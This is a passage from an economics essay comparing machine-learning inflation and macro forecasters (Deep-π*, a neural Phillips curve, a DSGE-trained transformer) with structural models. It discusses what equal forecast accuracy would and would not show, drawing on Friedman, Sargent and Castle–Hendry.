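Inflation, π, returns gradually to its trend, π*. The network uses 122 monthly US indicators to calculate τ, the level towards which this month's economic conditions pull the trend. If the trend is 2% and τ is 30%, the trend rises to 2.14%. The small weight on τ keeps the trend smooth, and a cap on τ limits how far one extreme month can move the trend.

In the basic design, each layer of the network has about half as many units as the one before, from 122 inputs down to a single output. Another design first averages each indicator over the current and past months, with more weight on recent months and on months that resemble the present. Montes-Galdón trains both designs in two ways, to find either the current trend that best fits inflation today or the forward-looking trend that best predicts inflation over the next 12 months.

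To explain the trend, he sorts the indicators into nine groups and runs the network on all 512 combinations of them, with the missing groups at their median values. This gives exact Shapley values. Because the trend is a weighted sum of past values of τ, the contributions to τ also add up to the trend. The table shows the contributions, in percentage points, to the rise in each trend from January 2019 to its peak after the pandemic:

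| Group | Current trend, basic design | Current trend, averaging design | Forward-looking trend, basic design | Forward-looking trend, averaging design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activity | 1.45 | 0.83 | 1.95 | 0.66 |
| Employment | 2.08 | 2.76 | 1.73 | 0.81 |
| Money and credit | 0.49 | 1.03 | 0.66 | 2.78 |
| Interest and exchange rates | 0.24 | 1.02 | 0.78 | 1.30 |
| Prices, including energy | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.38 | −0.07 |
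| Total rise | 5.12 | 5.34 | 4.91 | 5.56 |

In both designs, employment contributed most to the current trend. For the forward-looking trend, the basic design points to activity and jobs, while the averaging design attributes half the rise to money and credit. About half of that contribution comes from the credit surge of the preceding months, which stays in the averages. Neither design forecast significantly better than the other, so their accuracy is no basis for choosing between the two explanations, and Montes-Galdón treats the disagreement as model uncertainty.

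The explanation also changes as later data are added. When estimated on the full sample, the forward-looking trend peaked in March 2021, more than a year before inflation did. When estimated month by month, it peaked at 10.7% in June 2022, the same month as annual inflation. At that point the basic design attributed 5.6 points of the rise since 2019 to employment. A year later the figure was 2.1 points, partly because inflation had fallen while the labour market stayed tight, and because the retrained network gave employment less weight.

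Montes-Galdón compares forecasts of average inflation over the following year, made at 12 quarterly dates from 2021 to 2023. These are the RMSEs in percentage points:

| Forecaster | Rising inflation (2021 Q1–2022 Q2) | Falling inflation (2022 Q3–2023 Q4) | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-looking trend, basic design | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Forward-looking trend, averaging design | 2.15 | 2.13 | 2.14 |
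| Autoregression | 2.47 | 1.69 | 2.12 |
| UC-SV | 2.82 | 2.53 | 2.68 |
| No-change (past year's average) | 3.46 | 3.02 | 3.25 |
| Professional forecasters | 4.29 | 0.51 | 3.05 |

In early 2021 professional forecasters expected inflation of about 2% over the next year, the forward-looking trend pointed to nearly 4%, and the outcome was 7.3%. The professionals did much better once inflation began to fall. The ranking is uncertain because the twelve forecasts overlap and amount to only about three independent years of evidence. The network's point forecasts are about as accurate as the autoregression's, so its clearest advantage is that it also provides a breakdown by group. Montes-Galdón stresses that the groups are not structural shocks. Employment, for example, reflects both labour supply and labour demand.

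### Networks with a Phillips curve inside

Deep-π* mixes all its indicators in one network and separates their contributions afterwards. Goulet Coulombe (2022), in *A Neural Phillips Curve and a Deep Output Gap*, separates them from the start. In the textbook Phillips curve, inflation depends on expected inflation and on the output gap, which measures how far demand exceeds what the economy can supply. Economists observe neither directly. Goulet Coulombe adds commodity prices and lets a separate part of the network, called a hemisphere, estimate each term:

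inflation next quarter = long-run expectations + short-run expectations + activity + commodities + error

The long-run hemisphere uses only the date as input. The short-run hemisphere uses past inflation, other price indexes and surveys of expected inflation. The activity hemisphere uses data on jobs, industrial production and national accounts, and the commodity hemisphere uses oil, gas and metals prices. Inputs can interact freely within a hemisphere, but the forecast is the sum of the hemispheres' outputs, so each hemisphere's contribution can be read directly in points of inflation. The network has over 2 million parameters and only about 240 quarters of data, so Goulet Coulombe calculates each quarter's contributions from networks that did not train on that quarter.

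The data determine how much activity contributes to inflation, but not the size of the output gap. A contribution of 1 point could come from a gap of 2% with a coefficient of 0.5, or a gap of 4% with a coefficient of 0.25. To separate the gap from the coefficient, Goulet Coulombe assumes that the coefficient changes only with time and cannot be negative, and fixes the scale of the gap to match an official estimate.

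Trained on data up to 2019, the network forecast annualised inflation above 4.5% from late 2020. In the network, the upswing came from a jump in short-run expectations, followed by a strongly positive output gap. Its forecasts were typically much better than those of traditional Phillips curves, but those curves seldom beat an autoregression by much.

The researcher names the hemispheres. When Goulet Coulombe replaced the short-run expectations data with past inflation alone, the expectations component looked much the same except in 2021, so for most of the sample it could equally well be called inertia. Deep-π* has no group for expectations, and its estimates attribute the 2021 surge mainly to employment, activity and money. The two models therefore disagree partly because the researchers grouped the inputs differently.

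*Infusing economically motivated structure into machine learning methods*, a Bank of England working paper by Buckmann and Potjagailo (2025), places the neural Phillips curve in a wider family of block-additive models. The modeller divides the indicators into economically meaningful blocks, and the learner can find any pattern within a block but no interactions across blocks. In the example with tightness and energy, separate blocks could not represent the 0.2TE term. This loss may matter in practice, since interactions with other groups made up 11% to 28% of the size of most groups' contributions in Deep-π*'s basic design.

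Buckmann and Potjagailo also describe monotonicity constraints, which fix the direction of a relationship. A modeller might require that stronger demand never lowers the inflation forecast. Such constraints help to separate influences that work in opposite directions, such as demand and supply. Buckmann, Potjagailo and Philip Schnattinger use them in boosted trees to divide UK inflation into demand and supply components, and find that a tight labour market amplified the recent surge.

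These constraints resemble the sign restrictions in an SVAR, but they restrict how an indicator enters a forecast rather than the effects of a shock. Buckmann and Potjagailo accept that the models remain predictive, reduced-form tools. They expect constraints to reduce accuracy in some cases and improve it in others, where ruling out implausible patterns reduces overfitting. They consider it an open question whether additive models can match random forests on economic data.

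### A transformer trained mostly on a DSGE model's simulations

Economic theory can also enter through the training data. *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, by Siddhartha Chib, Fei Tan and Zhixun Zhang, does this with a small transformer, the type of network behind large language models. The steps are:

1. Estimate the Smets–Wouters DSGE model on 50 quarters of US data, from 1947 to 1959. The version they use allows for extreme shocks and changing volatility.
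2. Draw 10,000 plausible sets of parameters and simulate 1,000 quarters from each, which gives 10 million artificial quarters.
3. Divide each of seven series, such as inflation and output growth, into ten ranges, or bins, that each hold about a tenth of the training observations. Every value becomes one of ten symbols, much like a word in a text.
4. Train one transformer per series to predict the next quarter's bin from the last four quarters of all seven series. Each batch of training examples is 90% simulated and 10% real, and the real data are 231 quarters from 1960 to 2017.

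Chib and colleagues mix simulated and real data throughout training because the usual method of training on simulations and then adjusting the network on real data would let the 10 million simulated quarters outweigh the 231 real ones. The 90% share works like the strength of a Bayesian prior. The network has about 50,000 parameters and trains in minutes on a laptop.

They tested it on the 31 quarters from late 2017 to mid-2025 against a VAR with four lags. The table shows how many quarters each model put in the right bin and the probability it typically gave to the bin that occurred, both calculated from the published scores. A blind guess would get about 3 quarters right and give the bin that occurred a probability of about 10%.

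| Series | VAR | Transformer, 90% simulated data | Transformer, 10% simulated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | 2 (3%) | 4 (10%) | 4 (10%) |
| Consumption growth | 5 (5%) | 6 (11%) | 6 (10%) |
| Investment growth | 5 (5%) | 5 (12%) | 5 (11%) |
| Wage growth | 4 (12%) | 4 (10%) | 2 (10%) |
| Hours worked | 25 (63%) | 25 (50%) | 24 (57%) |
| Inflation | 6 (2%) | 6 (13%) | 5 (11%) |
| Interest rate | 15 (20%) | 22 (42%) | 18 (30%) |
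| Total correct, out of 217 | 62 | 72 | 64 |

With 90% simulated data, the transformer matched or beat the VAR's hit count on every series, and seven of its ten extra hits came from the interest rate. It also gave the actual outcome a higher probability than the VAR did on five of the seven series. For output, consumption and investment, though, that probability was close to what a random guess would give. The VAR did worse than a random guess on these three series, probably because it gave high probability to the wrong outcomes in the pandemic quarters. Much of the transformer's advantage on them came from spreading probability more evenly across outcomes.

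Cutting the simulated share to 10% lost eight of the ten extra hits, which Chib and colleagues attribute to overfitting the short real sample. For hours worked, however, the network with less theory gave the actual outcomes a higher probability (57% against 50%). They suggest that the DSGE model may describe hours poorly, in which case the simulations trained the network on false patterns.

The advantage in probability forecasts remained on five of the seven series with 20 bins or a deeper network. The evidence is still thin because it covers only 31 quarters and the only comparison is with a conventional VAR. A Bayesian VAR with good shrinkage would have been a harder test, and a comparison with the DSGE model's own forecasts would have shown whether the transformer improved on the model it learned from.

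### When structure makes forecasts worse

*SciML in the Wild* uses annual data on five variables covering growth, inflation, debt and GDP for 23 countries, with either 35 or 65 years per country. It compares a network that learns how the variables change over time with one that starts from simplified economic equations and learns only the deviations from them. By the published scores, starting from the equations made the forecasts worse in 18 of the 23 countries.

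Training penalized a third network for breaking four rules of thumb, including that growth returns to its average and that GDP moves smoothly. Its average R² in India was −172, compared with 0.05 for the network without the rules. ARIMA was the most accurate in every country except India, but in 17 of the 23 countries it did worse than always predicting the average.

Structure hurt forecasts when the rules did not fit the economy, or stopped fitting it after a crisis or another break, because their bias then outweighed the reduction in estimation variance. The study also mentions unstable training. It applied the same rules of thumb to 23 very different economies, whereas Chib and colleagues used a DSGE model built for the United States. Chib and colleagues' results for hours worked still show the same kind of loss on a small scale. A forecaster can check for such a loss by training the same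 learner with and without the structure and comparing the errors on held-out data.

### What an identified impulse response still adds

In the two-variable VAR that illustrated impulse responses, a shock raised growth by 1 point and inflation by 0.5 points, and inflation was still 0.5 points higher a quarter later. Shapley values split the forecast of that later 0.5-point rise between the two indicators. Growth gets 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 points and current inflation gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 points. The impulse response attributes all 0.5 points to the shock, because the shock also caused the rise in current inflation.

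If the economist reorders the variables, the impulse response changes and the Shapley values for the same data do not. They need no identifying assumption, and so they cannot show what would happen if a central bank raised rates. The other methods differ mainly in where their economic content comes from:

| Method | What it gives a policymaker | Source of the economic meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values of a learner | Each indicator's share of a forecast | None beyond the names of the indicators |
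| Deep-π* | Each group's share of a movement in trend inflation | The equation for the trend and the choice of groups |
| Neural Phillips curve | Shares for expectations, activity and commodities | The choice of groups and the rule that their effects add up |
| Monotonicity constraints | Shares for opposing influences, such as demand and supply | Assumed directions |
| DSGE-trained transformer | A forecast with a probability for each bin | The simulated training data |
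| Identified impulse response | The path of the economy after a named shock | An identifying assumption |

Of the learners, the DSGE-trained transformer relies most on economic theory in its training but explains its forecasts the least. Although named shocks drive every simulated quarter, the network receives only the seven resulting series, so it cannot attribute a forecast to any of the shocks.

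Shapley values can describe causes if the underlying model does. *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model* (2024) uses them to divide the gap between two simulated outcomes of a structural model among the parameters that differ. If the structural model is right, each share is the effect of changing particular parameters.

Economists can also give a learner causal information. Buckmann and Potjagailo suggest using series of already identified shocks, or instruments for them, as inputs. A learner's response to a surprise interest-rate rise would then mean the same as in an SVAR and depend just as much on whether the surprises were measured correctly.

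## What equal accuracy would and would not show

The oil study could not show that its structural models matched the best learner, but a longer study might. Suppose that over 20 years of monthly forecasts, the RMSEs of a structural model and a flexible learner differed by no more than a margin the researchers had set beforehand. Without further premises, this result would not show that the learner had found the same economic structure, that the structural model was right, that nobody could forecast any better, or that everyone should now use the structural model.

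### Has the learner found the same structure?

Pokou and colleagues argue that a learner that matches a structural model's accuracy has probably "internalized, albeit opaquely, the same causal regularities". Economists could then use the structural model to interpret the learner's forecasts. The argument assumes that equal average errors mean similar forecasts, and that similar forecasts come from the same mechanism.

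Equal errors are compatible with very different forecasts. If two unbiased forecasts have the same RMSE and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical gap between them is

RMSE × √(2(1 − ρ))

If both forecasts have an RMSE of 2 points and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the forecasts typically differ by 2 points, as much as either one misses the outcome. At a correlation of 0.9, they still typically differ by 0.9 points.

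A high correlation between the two models' forecast errors proves little, because some of it comes from unforeseeable events that both models miss. If such events account for 90% of each model's squared error, the errors have a correlation of 0.9 even when the models' own mistakes are unrelated. Comparing how each model's forecasts differ from those of a plain autoregression is more informative. Models with the same structure should differ from it in the same months and in the same direction.

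Similar forecasts can also come from different mechanisms. Suppose one model forecasts the pump price of petrol from the price of crude oil, and another from the wholesale price of petrol. The models usually agree because crude and wholesale prices move together in most months. But after a refinery fire, the wholesale price jumps while the crude price does not, and only the second model forecasts a higher pump price. Even identical forecasts would not reveal causes. A drifting regression and the matching Gaussian process give the same one-month forecast, and neither contains an identifying assumption.

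The oil study's results contradict the claim that its Gaussian process learned what the TVP-SVAR already contained. If the Gaussian process had learned only the drift in the coefficients, fitting it to the errors of a model that already allows for drift would not have improved the forecasts. Yet adding it to the TVP-SVAR lowered the RMSE for Brent by 20%. Either it learned something the TVP-SVAR had missed or the gain is an artefact, and neither would support the claim.

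The claim could still be true of another learner, and researchers could test it. An encompassing test would show whether either forecast adds information to the other. Researchers could also give both models the same unusual inputs, such as an 80% rise in the oil price, and compare the results. The most demanding test is a change of policy. If a learner forecast as accurately as a structural model through several such changes, its accuracy would be hard to explain unless it had captured something about how people respond. Evidence from ordinary times is much weaker. In Xu's simulations, learners matched a DSGE model closely under normal conditions but made large errors after very large shocks.

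### Is the structural model right?

*The Methodology of Positive Economics* (Friedman 1953) makes the best-known argument for judging a theory by its forecasts. Friedman held that the only relevant test of a theory is to compare its predictions with experience, and that it is a mistake to test the realism of its assumptions. An expert billiard player does not solve equations before each shot, but assuming he plays as if he did would predict his shots well. The formula for a falling body ignores air resistance. It works for a compact ball dropped from a roof but not for a feather, and we can learn where it works only by trying it. By this argument, a DSGE model that forecasts as well as the best machine learning model passes the test, even though its households are implausibly far-sighted.

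But Friedman did not think passing the test proved a theory. He wrote that if one hypothesis fits the evidence, infinitely many others do too, and that the choice among them is partly arbitrary. For example, when a tax raises a good's price by exactly the amount of the tax, the market may be competitive with a flat supply curve, or it may be a monopoly facing a demand curve of a particular shape.

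His test also applies only to the phenomena a theory is supposed to explain. He described the task of economics as predicting the consequences of "any change in circumstances". Central banks build structural models largely to find out what happens when interest rates change, and a record of forecasts made under one unchanging policy barely tests whether the models can do this.

Thomas Sargent showed this gap formally. *The Observational Equivalence of Natural and Unnatural Rate Theories of Macroeconomics* (Sargent 1975) compares theories in which all changes in the money supply affect output with theories in which only unexpected changes do. Sargent explains in *Testing for Neutrality and Rationality* that the two kinds of theory can fit the data equally well as long as the central bank follows one rule.

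A simplified version shows why. Let y be output, in percent above normal, and m be money growth, in points above its average. The central bank has always followed the rule

mₜ = −0.4yₜ₋₁ + εₜ

so it slows money growth after a boom, and ε is the part of its decision that nobody can predict. Under the first theory, all money matters:

yₜ = 0.9yₜ₋₁ + 0.5mₜ + uₜ

Under the other, only surprises matter:

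yₜ = 0.7yₜ₋₁ + 0.5(mₜ − expected mₜ) + uₜ

People who know the rule expect money growth of −0.4yₜ₋₁, so the surprise is ε. Putting the rule into the first theory gives 0.9yₜ₋₁ − 0.2yₜ₋₁ + 0.5εₜ + uₜ, which is exactly the second theory. The two have the same forecasts and the same errors in every quarter. But suppose output was 2% above normal last quarter and the bank adopts a new rule that everyone understands:

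| Response of money growth | Expected output if all money matters | Expected output if only surprises matter |
|---|---|---|
| Old rule (0.8 points below average) | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| No response | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| Strong response (3.6 points below average) | 0% | 1.4% |

If all money growth affects output, the bank should respond strongly and can expect to bring output back to normal. If only surprise money growth affects output, no predictable response will, and the bank may as well keep money growth constant, a rule Friedman favoured. Responding strongly just in case would not harm output, but large swings in money growth would probably destabilise inflation and might bring no benefit.

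More data from the old rule would not help to choose between the theories. Both assign the same probability to any data that rule produces, so someone who thought one theory twice as likely as the other before seeing the data should still think so afterwards. Only a change in the rule can distinguish them. Sargent and Salih Neftci found one in US monetary policy in 1965. They rejected the hypothesis that the all-money equation had stayed the same across the change (p = 0.002), but not the hypothesis that the surprise equation had (p = 0.062). A similar test around a change after 1929 gave p-values of 0.008 and 0.076. Sargent called this evidence "fragmentary and unspectacular", and the surprise equation was nearly rejected both times, but forecasts under a single rule could not have provided any such evidence.

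Friedman's best-known forecast did not follow his method either. In the 1960s, the Phillips curve looked stable, and many economists thought that governments could accept more inflation in return for lower unemployment. In 1968 Friedman argued that this trade-off would not last. Workers would at first take jobs at wages that seemed high, then notice that prices had risen too and demand higher pay, and unemployment would return to its former level. High inflation and rising unemployment occurred together in the mid-1970s.

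Picchio points out in *When the “Realism of Assumptions” Mattered* that the Phillips curve was predicting well when Friedman attacked it by examining what workers believe. The philosopher Daniel Hausman compares examining a model's assumptions to looking under the hood of a used car. Buyers care only about how the car will drive, but they still look because a test drive doesn't reveal everything. A defender of Friedman could reply that the Phillips curve eventually did fail a test of prediction, once governments tried to exploit it. But governments had to choose a policy before that test took place.

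### Why a forecasting record says little about a model

The econometricians Jennifer Castle and David Hendry go further than Sargent. In *On not evaluating economic models by forecast outcomes* (2011), they argue that forecast accuracy has no necessary connection with the quality of a model, and show that good models can forecast badly and bad ones well. For example, NASA forecast that Apollo 13 would land on the Moon, but an oxygen tank exploded and it never did. Nobody rejected Newton's laws as a result, and calculations based on those laws soon gave the correct course home.

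Economic models fail in a similar way when the average of a series shifts. Suppose growth has averaged 3% a year, and half of any departure from that average carries over to the next year. The average then falls to 1%. Once growth has settled at 1%, the old model forecasts 3 + 0.5 × (1 − 3) = 2%, which is one percentage point too high every year. A no-change forecast would be right on average. Yet the old model may still be right about how shocks fade and how interest rates affect growth, and the no-change forecast gives no information about either.

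Forecasters can also improve a forecasting record without improving the model. If they add last year's error of −1 to this year's forecast, the bias disappears. But last year's error also contains noise, so in years without a shift this correction raises the RMSE by about 41%. A forecasting record therefore depends on how the forecasters used a model as well as on the model itself.

The opposite mistake is easy to miss when a series averages zero, as the monthly changes in the oil study nearly do. If the share of a change that carries over to the next month doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, the old model's forecasts are still right on average. Their RMSE is 9% higher at first and 20% higher once the series has become more volatile. A period of smaller shocks could hide that increase entirely, even though the model now misdescribes how the economy behaves.

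In *Evaluating a Model by Forecast Performance*, Clements and Hendry (2005) apply the argument to a model of US unemployment. They reject its builders' view that the model's good forecasts support the efficiency-wage theory behind it, in which employers motivate workers by paying them more than the market wage.

Castle and Hendry call judging models by forecasts "more like fools' gold than a gold standard", which is a little too strong. By their own analysis, one kind of forecast failure exposes a faulty model. If a variable's average shifts, a model that wrongly omits the variable will forecast badly, while one that includes it will not. They also mention Aris Spanos's finding on Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets well for centuries from a false theory. Its errors were larger than the Copernican system's and followed a pattern, which was enough to reject it. Economists can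 learn more from the pattern of a model's errors than from their average size.

Hendry and Mizon (2012) conclude that understanding an economy is essential for good policy advice but not necessarily for accurate forecasts. If a structural model forecast as accurately as a machine learning model, that would answer the common objection that its economic assumptions must reduce accuracy, but it would not show that those assumptions are true.

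### Is nothing left to predict?

Castle and Hendry explain that a limit on predictability exists only for a fixed set of information and a fixed interval between observations. Two very different methods can therefore have the same error without having reached the limit of what anyone can predict. For example, two models that use last quarter's official statistics may be equally accurate, and both may be less accurate than one that uses weekly electricity consumption.

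The two models may also tie only because of the sample size. Suppose that with 231 quarters of data, a structural model has a squared bias of 8% of the noise variance and an estimation variance of 3%, while a learner has no bias but an estimation variance of 11%. Both then have an error 11% above the noise variance, so they are equally accurate, and neither has reached the limit set by the noise. With half the data, the structural model would be more accurate, with an excess error of 14% against the learner's 22%, but with four times the data, the learner would be more accurate, with about 3% against 9%. Even at 231 quarters, an average of the two forecasts would be more accurate than either one, unless their errors were identical.

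A tie on one accuracy measure also does not imply a tie on others. One forecaster might miss by 1 point every quarter, and another might be exactly right in 24 quarters out of 25 and miss by 5 points in the other. Both have an RMSE of 1, but the first has an average miss of 1 point and the second only 0.2. A bank that could not survive a 5-point surprise would still choose the first. Likewise, a tie on RMSE would not show whether the oil study's copula layers improve forecasts of risk.

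Rankings can even depend on whether accuracy is measured on levels or changes, as Castle and Hendry show with simulated data. Suppose an economist forecasts the next four quarters of a price index from one starting date. Forecaster A is 2 points too low in every quarter. Forecaster B is alternately 1.5 points too high and 1.5 points too low. For the level of the index, B is more accurate, with an RMSE of 1.5 against 2. For the quarterly changes, A is wrong only in the first quarter and has an RMSE of 1 against B's 2.7.

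### Should everyone use the interpretable model?

If a structural model is as accurate as a black-box model and also explains its forecasts, the explanation comes with no loss of accuracy. But an explanation is not useful for every purpose, and the structural model may cost more to run.

For some decisions, only the forecast matters. A city deciding how many snowplough drivers to put on shift needs to know whether it will snow, and its choice will not affect the weather. Economists call these prediction policy problems, a term from a 2015 paper by Jon Kleinberg and others. Pereira lists credit scoring and the choice of which tax returns to audit as examples, and argues that prediction is a scientific aim in its own right, which economists should not treat as inferior to explanation. Regularities can guide decisions long before anyone can explain them, and may also show theorists what is left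 to explain.

One objection to relying on prediction alone is that if we can't explain a regularity, we can't foresee when it will stop. For example, taxpayers who learn what triggers an audit will change their returns. But having an explanation often doesn't help us foresee this either. Central banks' structural models failed to predict the inflation surge of 2021 to 2023 even though every equation had an economic meaning. So prediction is a reasonable aim where the decision does not change the behaviour that the model learned from, and where someone keeps checking that the regularity still holds.

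When only the forecast matters, the choice between two equally accurate models depends on cost. Friedman wrote that the gains from a more accurate theory must be weighed against the cost of achieving them. By the same reasoning, an explanation that nobody will use does not justify extra cost. The Czech National Bank's random forest runs without human intervention, while the Bank of England's staff had to keep COMPASS going with makeshift fixes.

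A central bank that has to explain its decisions to the public needs more than a forecast. Mustacchi (2026), in *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*, argues that leaving the final decision to humans is not enough, because a model can shape their reasoning well before they decide. A bank should be able to reconstruct what a system produced, who reviewed it, what limitations they found, whether anyone overrode it and who took responsibility for using it.

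A bank could keep such a record for a random forest and fail to keep one for a DSGE model. The demand shocks that Alan Taylor complained about came from a structural model. But Mustacchi also expects reviewers to understand the output well enough to reject it, which is easier when they can follow how the model works. The explanation should also be stable. In one version of Deep-π*, the estimate of employment's contribution to trend inflation more than halved within a year, and a bank that had quoted the first figure in public would have had to explain the change.

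To choose a policy, the bank needs to know what its own action will do. Sargent's example shows that a model can be accurate and easy to interpret and still give the wrong answer. He writes that what matters is whether there is reason to believe the model's relationships will stay the same when policy changes. Evidence that they will has to come from past policy changes, experiments or credible instruments.

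### How much accuracy an explanation is worth

A structural model may well be slightly less accurate than the best learner, as in the oil study, and a user then has to decide how much accuracy to give up. Suppose a central bank forecasts that inflation will be s points above target if it does nothing. It believes that each point on interest rates lowers inflation by b̂ points, while the true effect is b. It therefore raises rates by s/b̂, and inflation ends up away from target by

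forecast error + s(1 − b/b̂)

If the two parts are unrelated, the expected squared miss is

RMSE² + (average of s²) × (1 − b/b̂)²

Suppose the learner's RMSE is 1 point and the average of s² is 4, so the bank typically faces 2 points of excess inflation. With only the learner and some old correlations, the bank thinks interest rates are twice as powerful as they are, so b/b̂ is 0.5. The expected squared miss is 1 + 1 = 2. If a structural model raises b/b̂ to 0.7, the second term falls to 0.36, and the bank is better off as long as the structural model's RMSE is less than 28% above the learner's. If it raises b/b̂ only to 0.55, the limit is 9%. If it does not improve the estimate of b at all, any loss of accuracy leaves the bank worse off.

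The bank could avoid this choice by taking its forecast from the learner and the effect of interest rates from the structural model. The learner's forecast usually has past policy built into it, though, so the bank would first have to work out what that policy was. In Sargent's example, with output 2% above normal, a learner trained under the old rule would forecast 1.4%. If all money matters, the forecast without a policy response is 1.8%. A bank that mistook the first figure for the second would tighten too little and leave output 0.4% above normal, even if it knew the effect of money exactly.

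The formula also shows when a wrong explanation is worse than none. If the bank doesn't know what interest rates do and leaves them alone, the expected squared miss is RMSE² plus the average of s². Acting on the explanation is worse than doing nothing if b/b̂ is above 2 or below 0, meaning that the true effect is more than twice the estimate or has the opposite sign. Suppose inflation is heading for 2 points above target and the bank believes that each point on interest rates lowers it by 0.2 points, when the true effect is 0.5. The bank raises rates by 10 points, and inflation ends up 3 points below target. If the bank instead overestimates the effect of interest rates, it does too little but still ends up closer to its target than if it had done nothing.

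Allowing for uncertainty reduces the damage. If the bank estimates the effect at 0.5 points with a standard deviation of 0.25 points, the rate rise with the smallest expected squared miss is 80% of the one it would choose if it were certain. Reporting a structural model's estimate without a margin of error encourages the full response. The oil study gives no margins of error for its impulse responses, and the account of the dollar's effect on oil may have the wrong sign. An oil importer who relied on that account to hedge against a stronger dollar could do worse than one who had only the learner's forecast.
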